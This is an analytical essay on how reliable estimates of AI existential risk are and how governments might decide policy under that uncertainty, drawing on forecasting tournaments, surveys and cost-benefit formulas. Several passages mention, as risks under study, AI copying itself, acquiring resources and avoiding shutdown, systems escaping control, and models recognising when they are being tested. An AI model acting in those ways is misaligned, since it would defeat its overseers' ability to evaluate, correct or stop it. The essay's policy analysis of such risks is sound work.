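Estimates of the risk from AI differ so much between groups that a government cannot simply pick one and act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that governments should not rely on any estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They republished the essay in October 2026, when such estimates had become much more prominent in public debate, and said the newer ones were no more rigorous.

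They accept that people can give probabilities for unique events, and they don't mind academics or companies doing so, but they object to public policy that depends on the numbers. In their view, a forecaster can convince a sceptic only by pointing to similar past cases, reasoning from a reliable theory, or showing a record of good judgement. They think none of these is available for extinction from AI.

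### Past cases, theory and judgement

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the *reference class*. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20 per cent, which an insurer can tolerate. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

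The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who introduced the idea of superforecasters, holds that even events that seem unique can be compared with several classes of past events. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but someone forecasting whether Greece would leave could look at failed negotiations, treaty withdrawals and forced currency changes. A forecaster can do the same for AI, although the classes fit much less well and the resulting range of estimates is much wider.

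The lack of a good reference class also undermines very low estimates. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend based on deaths from AI so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe today's systems rather than the ones people fear. Someone who says 0.01 per cent because nothing like this has ever happened is also relying on a reference class. Without a good one, the risk is uncertain but not necessarily small.

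Theory can sometimes be used to estimate a risk when there are no past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global famine, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this estimate because the system is purely physical. The nearest equivalents for AI are models that predict when AGI will arrive by comparing computers with the human brain. Those models rest on much shakier assumptions and don't cover loss of control.

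A model without a validated theory can still show which assumptions matter. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, multiplied a series of uncertain steps and put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6 per cent, while warning that averages mislead when the steps are this uncertain. Suppose, as an invented example, that a catastrophe needs three independent things to happen, and an analyst thinks the true probability of each is equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent. Her average for each step is 50 per cent, so her average for all three is

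$$0.5^3 = 0.125,$$

or 12.5 per cent. But in half of the possible combinations at least two steps have the low value, and the risk is below 1 per cent. Both descriptions of her beliefs are correct. If she has to decide now, without knowing which combination is the real one, 12.5 per cent is the figure to use.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a different problem with the comparison. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making better products. One forecaster may say 2 per cent because she expects strict regulation, and another because he thinks the danger is small. A commenter on Hanania's article noted that it would be wrong to cite the first forecaster's low figure as a reason not to regulate. Organisers could reduce the confusion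 by asking for estimates under different policies, as Sarma and colleagues recommend for AGI forecasts generally.

### Whether a good record would show

That leaves judgement as the basis for the estimates. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. When Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons forecasters gave, they found speculation that anyone might offer and hardly any quantitative models. They also doubt that past success can show whom to trust. For example, a forecaster who is very good at predicting elections would not be credible if they predicted that aliens will land next year.

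They add a mathematical argument about rare events. Imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1 per cent, and so would rate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousand times too high. Call G's minimum $\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and suppose the true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The forecasters then differ on only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions. On those, G's expected Brier score is worse by $(\varepsilon - p)^2$, where $p$ is the true probability, and this averages $\varepsilon^2/3$. Across all questions, G's disadvantage is

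$$\varepsilon \times \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3} = \frac{\varepsilon^3}{3} \approx 0.0000003$$

Luck changes individual scores by far more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take roughly a trillion questions to be 95 per cent sure of seeing F ahead.

The figure of a trillion assumes that F and G answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck affects both equally and cancels out. A similar calculation gives roughly 100,000 questions, or about 1,000 if every event has a true chance below 1 per cent. Researchers will never have 1,000 AI catastrophes to score, but they could collect 1,000 rare events of other kinds and find out who habitually exaggerates small risks. They would still face the reference class problem, because they would have to assume that the habit carries over to AI.

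Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. A forecaster who is unsure whether a risk is 0.01 or 3 per cent is therefore safer answering near the top of that range. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote, though, that she gets the best expected score by reporting her mean estimate. The mean is higher than her middle guess, but someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs to know it.

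Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, gives a more practical reply in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says people who make decisions about AI already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them. Congress, for example, does not hold hearings on a risk that everyone puts at zero. Published numbers let other people see an official's starting point and dispute it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, adds that forecasters who state probabilities can be held to account for them.

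This is a good reason to write the numbers down, but publishing a number doesn't make it reliable. People also interpret the same number differently. When Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word only for a figure about a thousand times lower.

Their argument succeeds against anyone who treats 3 per cent as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the true risk is lower. As one of their readers pointed out, the same uncertainty applies to their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A comparison of the same experts' estimates under slow and rapid progress depends less on the accuracy of each figure, because an expert who exaggerates both may still be right about which is larger.

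Narayanan and Kapoor do support forecasting nearer-term outcomes, such as test scores and economic effects, and Narayanan advises the LEAP panel. But they worry that precise questions can be too easy. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96 per cent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the site defined this by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with this estimate but thought it meant little for policy.

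### Forecasts that have come due

The Forecasting Research Institute has reported how far both groups in the tournament underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
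| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts had expected the Olympiad result in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035. These four misses probably share one cause, the surprisingly rapid improvement of language models, so they are less damning than four unrelated misses would be.

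The same people expected too much of green technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth of what the superforecasters had predicted. So these forecasters did not underestimate new technology in general.

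Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it cannot correct an error that nearly everyone makes in the same direction.

Events in 2026 may have made other forecasts out of date. In September OpenAI said its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Klainerman (2026) reports in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that it took as many as 10,000 AI agents. If mathematicians confirm the proof, AI will have reached a milestone that researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a 50 per cent chance of arriving by about 2050. In that case, the quarter of LEAP's experts who put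 the chance of something similar by 2040 below 30 per cent will also have been much too cautious.

Such cases are easy to overinterpret. An event forecast for 2050 may already have happened by 2026, but nobody can show until after 2050 that it is late. A collection of surprises from long-range forecasts will therefore contain only events that came sooner than expected. The tournament's short-range questions don't have this problem, since they had fixed dates and the organisers scored them whatever happened.

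Older predictions, whose dates have passed, often erred in the other direction, expecting progress too soon. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon expected machines to be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Klainerman recounts that the writer Vernor Vinge claimed in 1983 that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. These are individual statements, remembered partly because they were wrong, so they don't show what a typical researcher believed. Still, experts have been decades too early before, so their next errors may not be in the same direction as the recent ones.

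### From capability to catastrophe

Forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions, such as those about test scores, seems to do little to show whose extinction estimates to trust. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. The most accurate quarter did not consistently hold either high or low estimates. But the test used only 38 questions, and more can be scored in 2030.

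The Institute's adversarial collaboration shows why the two kinds of error can come apart. According to Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the median sceptic thought there was a 90 per cent chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median worried participant said 88 per cent. Yet the sceptics' final estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12 per cent. If someone holds both of the sceptics' median views, and thinks the catastrophe requires AI of this kind, her probability of catastrophe given such AI is

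$$\frac{0.0012}{0.9} \approx 0.0013,$$

or 0.13 per cent. Proof that the technology was coming would raise her estimate only from 0.12 to 0.13 per cent.

Errors about speed are more relevant. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median worried participant expected it in 2045. Someone whose risk estimate is low because she expects centuries of gradual change has good reason to raise it if AI keeps advancing faster than forecast. LEAP's experts also gave a much higher risk of mass death under rapid progress. But nobody can turn a missed forecast about mathematics into a specific probability of extinction.

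Klainerman, a mathematician, denies that the link exists. He accepts that many of the new AI proofs are correct, but says they show neither an ability to invent new theories nor the self-sustaining improvement that many extinction scenarios depend on. He contrasts Abel's proof that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree with Galois's later theory, which explained why and transformed algebra. An AI that produced only results like Abel's would still be a powerful research tool, and it could be dangerous without inventing a new branch of mathematics. His argument therefore bears more on one route to catastrophe than on the total risk.

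### Why eight weeks of argument changed so little

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the two sides had not talked enough. The Institute therefore ran the adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. It chose 11 sceptics, including nine superforecasters, who had given good reasons for putting the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent. It also recruited 11 people it expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

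The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky and questioned specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Both sides learned to describe each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the remaining disagreement.

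| Median estimate | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |

Here "existential catastrophe" meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics gave a higher probability to a less extreme disaster that killed most people, but the gap between the groups remained large.

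Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4. Their estimates were partly forecasts about policy. If a government did less because the estimates had fallen, it would remove one of the reasons they fell.

Rosenberg and colleagues traced the disagreement to several beliefs about the longer term:

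- how soon AI will far exceed people in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

The sceptics reasoned from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from what happened to other species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

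A reader of *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* thought this last difference counted against the worried group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and this one had failed to persuade people with good forecasting records. Another reader replied that the worried participants thought the other side had the long argument, since they believed humanity would survive only if many things went right. The choice between these views greatly affects the estimate. If extinction requires ten independent things to happen, each with a 50 per cent chance, its probability is about 0.1 per cent. If survival requires ten, each with a 95 per cent chance, the probability of extinction is about 40 per cent. Neither calculation is evidence until someone shows which things are necessary.

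The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They and the organisers came up with about 250. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory.

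The effect of this question on one typical pair shows how little a good crux achieved. A sceptic with the alias Blake put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2 per cent, and a worried participant called Yael put it at 22.9 per cent, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5 per cent and Blake would hardly move, so the gap would widen to 30.3 points. If METR did not find them, Yael would fall to 19.4 per cent and the gap would narrow to 19.2. The organisers combined the pair's forecasts into a 22 per cent chance that the abilities would be found. The expected gap is then

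$$0.22 \times 30.3 + 0.78 \times 19.2 \approx 21.6,$$

only about one point smaller than before. The people who disagreed most about 2100 mostly expected to go on disagreeing in 2030, whatever happened in between. The Hugging Face attack does not settle this question by itself, because an evaluator would have to conclude that models had all three abilities.

Another of the 250 questions was whether several well-known alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of catastrophe. If they did, the worried group would become much less worried, while a typical sceptic would not change their estimate. Each group also said it would learn a lot from seeing its own peers change their minds. This may be sensible, because trusted colleagues change their minds for a reason, but it means that fewer people are weighing the evidence independently than the number of participants suggests.

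Such lasting disagreement looks strange in light of a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann. He proved that rational people must agree if they start with the same prior probabilities and their current probabilities are common knowledge. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. That assumption clearly failed here. In most forecasting, evidence gradually outweighs the differences in people's priors, but there is so little direct evidence on AI catastrophe that people's estimates still depend mostly on their priors.

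Scientists who try adversarial collaboration on other subjects don't usually convert each other either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent reported that someone had shifted their beliefs, 24 per cent reported no shift, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. So the continued disagreement about AI doesn't show that either side was unreasonable. The AI collaboration also involved two groups of 11, chosen for their opposed views, so it can't show how easily a more typical expert would change her mind.

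### Who counts as an expert

If both sides are thoughtful and cannot agree, a government might ask which is better qualified. The tournament's results give little support for favoring superforecasters over AI experts, who did about as well overall and better on questions about AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor would give superforecasters more weight, because earlier research found that trained forecasters do better than subject specialists.

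Most tests of forecasting skill have also used short-term questions. Rosenberg and colleagues note that in a leading project comparing superforecasters with other people, the average question stayed open for 214 days. On some subjects, experts have beaten simple extrapolation over 25 years, though they were much less accurate than over two years. Nobody has comparable results for questions that run to 2100. Knowing how to train a model also gives a researcher no special insight into how legislators will respond to an accident.

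AI researchers and AI safety researchers are both self-selected groups. People often go into AI research because they believe the technology can change the world, and that belief may also make it easy to imagine the change going badly. Safety researchers choose their jobs because they think the danger is serious. Narayanan and Kapoor think that giving a high probability of doom has become a way for safety researchers to show commitment. They suspect that the forecasting community also leans toward high estimates because it overlaps with effective altruism.

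Selection can also lower estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions that choosing an AI career could bias researchers towards seeing less danger. People who think a technology may kill everyone are less likely to make a career of building it, and those who have spent years building it have a motive to believe it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor say they find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive, and they leave those reasons out because they think people who want restrictions must justify their figures. Even if they are right about that, anyone who wants to know the size of the risk has to consider errors in both directions.

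The same Harvard study shows how much people's estimates depend on whom they have listened to. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believes superhuman AI would probably be fatal, spoke for 13 minutes, then answered questions from a moderator and the audience for about 50 more. Among 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from around 50 to around 70 per cent. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The newcomers may have learned something important or heard one side's best case for the first time. They also became more confident, but a persuasive speaker can have that effect even when he is wrong.

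Companies' interests are just as ambiguous. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which Klainerman calls paradoxical. A high estimate can make a company's product look powerful and support rules that smaller rivals would struggle to follow, but a low one can help the company avoid regulation and reassure investors. Outsiders can't tell from these interests alone whether an executive's estimate is too high or too low. Someone who accuses companies he has worked for, as the researcher Jacob Coxon did with OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026, has less obvious reason to exaggerate, but he could still be mistaken.

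Other sources have financial or personal ties too. Open Philanthropy paid for the adversarial collaboration and supported work on AI risk. Soares co-authored the study of his own talk. Hanania's article, which doubts that there is any expert consensus, had a sponsor that was recruiting software engineers for work on AI. These ties don't prove that anyone's conclusions are wrong. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and that outsiders try to break the most influential models. This would help most with capability forecasts, where outsiders have something to check.

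### When many answers come from the same sources

If experts can't settle their differences, agreement among many separate judges would be valuable, and language models seem to provide it. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, published in November 2026, Julian Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment, repeating it five times at every reasoning setting each model offered. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the models' answers varied only a fifth as much as the researchers' had.

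Kauk concludes that the models' answers are not independent judgements and probably echo what people have written, so they should not be counted as 241 separate opinions in favour of 10 per cent. Developers train their models on much of the same text, including published surveys of experts, and adjust the models' behaviour in similar ways. In 18 per cent of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters.

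The effect of shared sources is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let $n$ be the number of respondents and $\rho$ the correlation between any two respondents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If every respondent is equally accurate, averaging them is only as good as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Nobody knows $\rho$ for the models' errors about extinction. If it were 0.5, the 241 models would be worth about two independent judges. The formula applies to people as well. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,321 researchers who answered this question in 2023 would be worth about ten, and surveying a million more would not bring the number above ten.

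Some of the results don't look like simple copying. The most expensive models, which tend to be the most capable, gave estimates of about 13 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the cheapest. More reasoning hardly changed the models' best guess but raised the top of their plausible range. The 10 per cent matches the researchers' median from the 2024 survey, but AI Impacts published that result only in September 2026, and at least half the models had come out by early March. Those earlier models can't have learned the figure from that publication, though their training data could have included the wider discussion that shaped the researchers' views.

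Newer models also agreed with each other more closely than older ones did. Kauk considers whether models are beginning to understand their own abilities, in which case their estimates might contain new information. Greater overlap in training data would produce the same pattern. He suggests testing whether the estimates follow models' measured capabilities, and whether they stay near 10 per cent when developers remove published estimates from the training data.

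Human forecasters face a similar problem whenever someone publishes a survey. The tournament rewarded participants for predicting each other's long-range forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that future participants could start from the published medians and adjust them slightly, because everyone else would probably do the same. The estimates might then move closer together without anyone having learned more about AI. Organisers could guard against this by asking participants for their estimates and reasons before showing them any earlier results, and by recording which sources they used.

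## How likely is likely enough to act

An uncertain estimate can be good enough for some decisions. If the probability of catastrophe could be anywhere from 1 to 20 per cent, that uncertainty hardly matters for a policy that is worthwhile above 0.1 per cent, but it makes the decision very hard for a policy that is worthwhile only above 10 per cent. Officials can therefore work out how high the probability must be to justify a particular policy before they argue about whose estimate to trust.

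### The break-even probability

Let $p$ be the probability of a catastrophe if the government does nothing, and $L$ the loss it would cause. The expected loss is $pL$. A policy that costs $C$ and removes a fraction $r$ of the risk lowers the probability to $(1-r)p$, so it is worth having if

$$C + (1-r)pL < pL,$$

or, more simply, if $C < rpL$. The break-even probability, $p^*$, is the one at which the two sides are equal:

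$$p^* = \frac{C}{r \times L}$$

Take an invented case. Governments spend $100 billion on a policy that removes 1 per cent of the risk, and the catastrophe would cost $8,000 trillion. Then

$$p^* = \frac{\$100 \text{ billion}}{0.01 \times \$8{,}000 \text{ trillion}} = 0.00125,$$

or 0.125 per cent, which is one in 800. If the risk were 5 per cent, the policy would lower it only to 4.95 per cent, but on these figures that small change would be worth $4 trillion, 40 times what it cost.

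The $8,000 trillion is $1 million for each of 8 billion people. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about whether a court could stop a particle accelerator that some feared might destroy the Earth, calculated $L$ the same way but used $5 million per life. American policymakers use about $10 million. Using that figure here would make $L$ ten times larger and the break-even probability ten times smaller.

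These figures exclude people not yet born. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, would include them, which would make $L$ vastly larger. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think democratic governments cannot use that argument, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

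In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones reached a similar conclusion by comparing AI with Covid-19. He estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its GDP during the pandemic, through reduced economic activity, to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. Many experts, he points out, think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year. If the danger would come within two decades, Jones thinks avoiding it could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1 per cent is justified even if future generations are given no value.

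The $100,000, though, is the price of removing the whole 1 per cent risk. If the money removed a tenth of it, the same reasoning would support a tenth of the spending, and Jones says the amount depends on how effective the spending is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has a similar limitation. It finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption every year, even on very low estimates of the risk, but it assumes that the payment guarantees a good outcome, which no real spending can do. The paper infers that the world spends far too little on AI safety. That may well be true, but the calculation can't show it without evidence of what more money would achieve.

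### What changes the answer

Small changes to the invented case move the break-even probability a long way:

| Change | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.125% |
| The policy removes 0.01% of the risk instead of 1% | 12.5% |
| The policy has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 1% and a 40% chance of raising it by 1% | 0.625% |
| The same, with equal chances | None |
| The policy delays AI and forfeits $5 trillion in benefits | About 6.4% |

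The fraction $r$ deserves more attention. Surveys have collected thousands of answers about $p$ but hardly any about how much a specific policy would reduce it. Even the questions in the MIT Delphi study covered only unspecified "practical measures".

The same gap weakens Winter and Bullock's claim that a 5 per cent chance of "some positive impact" justifies almost any expense. Whether it does depends on the size of the impact. Suppose a $100 billion programme has a 5 per cent chance of removing 0.01 per cent of the risk and otherwise does nothing. Then $r$ is 0.0005 per cent and the break-even probability is 250 per cent, so the programme would be a waste even if the catastrophe were certain. Their argument is sound only for measures that could plausibly make a real difference.

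A policy may also make things worse. If it has a probability $q$ of cutting the risk by a fraction $a$, and otherwise raises it by a fraction $b$, the value to use in the formula is

$$r = qa - (1-q)b$$

No probability of catastrophe can justify the policy when $r$ is zero, and when $r$ is negative, a higher probability strengthens the case against it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that $r$ is negative for limits on who can build powerful AI. Winter and Bullock doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the long-run danger, since research would continue in authoritarian states. Someone convinced that the risk is 30 per cent still has to answer these objections before recommending a restriction.

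Delay has a cost too. If $D$ is the expected value of the benefits that people lose by waiting, the formula becomes

$$p^* = \frac{C + D}{r \times L}$$

The $5 trillion in the table is less than a twentieth of the world's annual output, and it raises the break-even probability about fiftyfold. The lost benefits might include some protection against disaster. Winter and Bullock suggest that powerful AI could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that richer societies may invest more in avoiding catastrophe.

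In one model, even very large benefits do not justify accepting much risk of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes a benevolent planner deciding whether to allow transformative AI that would make the economy grow by 30 per cent a year. If the technology carries a one-time, immediate risk of extinction, the planner allows it only when that risk is below 0.28 per cent. The threshold is low because extra wealth matters less as people get richer, while extinction would take everything. It depends on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls, so a planner who also expected AI to add decades of healthy life might accept a higher risk.

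### Deciding without a trusted probability

Calculating expected value requires a probability for every outcome, and people who distrust the probabilities have looked for other decision rules. Suppose AI will turn out to be either manageable or dangerous, and a government has three options. The invented figures are total losses in trillions of dollars, including the cost of the policy.

| Policy | If AI is manageable | If AI is dangerous |
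|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Build expertise and require incident reports | 1 | 70 |
| License developers strictly | 40 | 40 |

Doing nothing has the highest expected value if the chance of danger is below about 3 per cent. Expertise and reporting are best between about 3 and 57 per cent, and licensing is best above that.

A strict precautionary rule is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst results here are 100, 70 and 40, so the choice is licensing, even if the chance of danger were one in a billion. The most extreme form of precaution bans any risky activity until someone proves it safe. Winter and Bullock call this simply bad policy, because regulation can do more harm than the risk it addresses. The European Union uses a milder version, weighing the drawbacks of regulating against those of not regulating.

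The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly criticizes precaution in general, but he defends a narrower principle for catastrophic harms. The main objection to the narrower principle is that acting and not acting may both lead to catastrophe. If AI might cause a pandemic but might also prevent one, a rule against catastrophe can't settle whether to build it without a comparison of the probabilities, which the rule was supposed to avoid.

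Richard Posner, an American judge, preferred cost-benefit analysis even for catastrophic risks. He valued each life less when the probability of losing it was very small, which kept tiny risks from dominating the analysis. *The Black Hole Case* objects that the value of a human life does not change with the probability that it will end. Without Posner's adjustment, the article's own calculation looks extremely unfavourable for particle accelerators. The Large Hadron Collider has since run for years without harming anyone, but that was likely even if the fears had been worth taking seriously.

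Another approach is to look for policies that do tolerably well whatever happens. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the main assumptions behind them prove wrong. One formal version is to choose the option whose greatest *regret* is smallest, where regret is the difference between an option's result and the best result available in the same scenario. In the table, the greatest regret is 60 for doing nothing, 30 for expertise and reporting, and 40 for licensing, so expertise and reporting is chosen without anyone having to estimate a probability.

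But someone had to supply the losses and choose the scenarios. If every figure for dangerous AI were ten times larger, the greatest regret would be 600 for doing nothing, 300 for expertise and reporting, and still 40 for licensing, so the rule would pick licensing. People who disagree about how bad the worst case could be will therefore disagree about which policy is robust.

### Tiny probabilities

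Expected value can also give too much influence to very unlikely claims. In Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks a man for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward the next day. The man doesn't believe him, but the mugger can always promise more. If the reward grows faster than the man's doubt, handing over the wallet eventually has the higher expected value.

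Pascal's wager is the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning behind some people's conviction that AI should be society's top priority. If extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, because it prevents every future life, then almost any probability of it is enough to justify that priority.

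Any limit below which a society ignores risks, such as a probability of one in a million, is arbitrary, and small risks ignored one at a time can add up. If a society takes a million independent one-in-a-million risks of the same disaster, the chance that the disaster happens at least once is about 63 per cent.

Estimates of several per cent are far above any such limit. People routinely insure themselves against losses much less likely than 5 per cent, or one in twenty. In early 2025 astronomers estimated that the asteroid 2024 YR4 had about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. They took the figure seriously enough to make more measurements, which all but ruled out an impact that year.

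The hypothetical $100 billion policy doesn't depend on infinite stakes either, since its $L$ covers only people now alive. A policy can come closer to a Pascal's mugging if $r$ is tiny. The chance that the policy itself prevents the catastrophe is $r \times p$, which is one in 2,000 when $r$ is 1 per cent and $p$ is 5 per cent. If $r$ were one in a billion, the chance would be one in 20 billion, and only an enormous $L$ could make the policy look worthwhile.

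Narayanan and Kapoor would not be satisfied by this, because they object to the quality of the estimates as well as to arguments from infinity. With billions of lives at stake, they say, even a 1 per cent risk would seem to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development, so a government had better know where the 1 per cent came from. That is fair for drastic measures. For cheaper ones, officials can test whether the doubt would change their decision. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and a quarter of the AI experts put it at 12 per cent or more. The $100 billion policy passes at either figure. With a $5 trillion delay added, it fails at 0.38 and passes at 12, and officials would have to decide whom to believe. (Some superforecasters gave figures so close to zero that even the cheaper version would fail.)

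A reader of Hanania's article made the related point that a 2 per cent and a 17 per cent chance of extinction call for very similar policies. This is true of any policy that becomes worthwhile below 2 per cent, but not of one that becomes worthwhile only at 6 per cent. An estimate used this way is one input among several. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* likewise recommends using probabilities to complement scenario planning and qualitative predictions.

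### The evidence dilemma

Waiting for more evidence can also be risky. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, says governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

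According to the report, evidence comes slowly because developers have incentives to withhold important information, test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and models now recognise more often that they are being tested. Researchers have good data on AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities, but they rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for dangers that might come with future abilities. The dilemma is therefore worst for the transformative scenario, where a government would most want evidence before acting.

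The report makes no specific policy recommendations, but governments have at least three ways to respond. They can adopt measures that would be useful in any scenario. Suppose a measure costs $C$ and brings ordinary benefits worth $B$, such as fewer successful cyberattacks on hospitals. The break-even probability is then

$$p^* = \frac{C - B}{r \times L},$$

and if $B$ is at least as large as $C$, the measure is worthwhile even if the chance of an AI catastrophe is zero. Narayanan and Kapoor call such policies "no regret". Their weakness is that they may not be enough. Better-defended hospitals would do little about a system that had already escaped control, or about a company that had lawfully become more powerful than its government.

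Governments can also try to reduce the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that little is known about how attackers actually use AI, since the main incident database draws on news reports and therefore depends on what journalists choose to cover. They want governments to fund research on such questions, require monitoring, and tell researchers which kinds of evidence would affect policy. They also want officials to consider how every AI policy affects what people can learn. For example, open models make it easier for outsiders to study risks, while closed ones may make it easier to monitor how people use them.

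The earlier table shows what information can be worth. If the chance that AI is dangerous is 30 per cent, expertise and reporting are the best choice, with an expected loss of $21.7 trillion. Suppose the government could find out the truth before choosing. It would do nothing if AI were manageable and license developers if AI were dangerous, for an expected loss of

$$0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 40 = 12$$

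trillion dollars. Perfect information would therefore be worth up to $9.7 trillion. Real research gives imperfect answers and is worth less, and it is worth nothing if the answer comes after the last moment to act.

Narayanan and Kapoor think research could resolve much of the uncertainty about catastrophic misalignment, because they regard it as a *speculative* risk, one whose true value might be zero. They contrast it with nuclear war, where much of the uncertainty is about future events that observation can't reveal. The YR4 estimate was speculative in their sense. But the asteroid's orbit didn't depend on what people did while astronomers measured it, whereas companies keep building new AI systems, and findings about one generation may not hold for the next.

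### Acting when a warning sign appears

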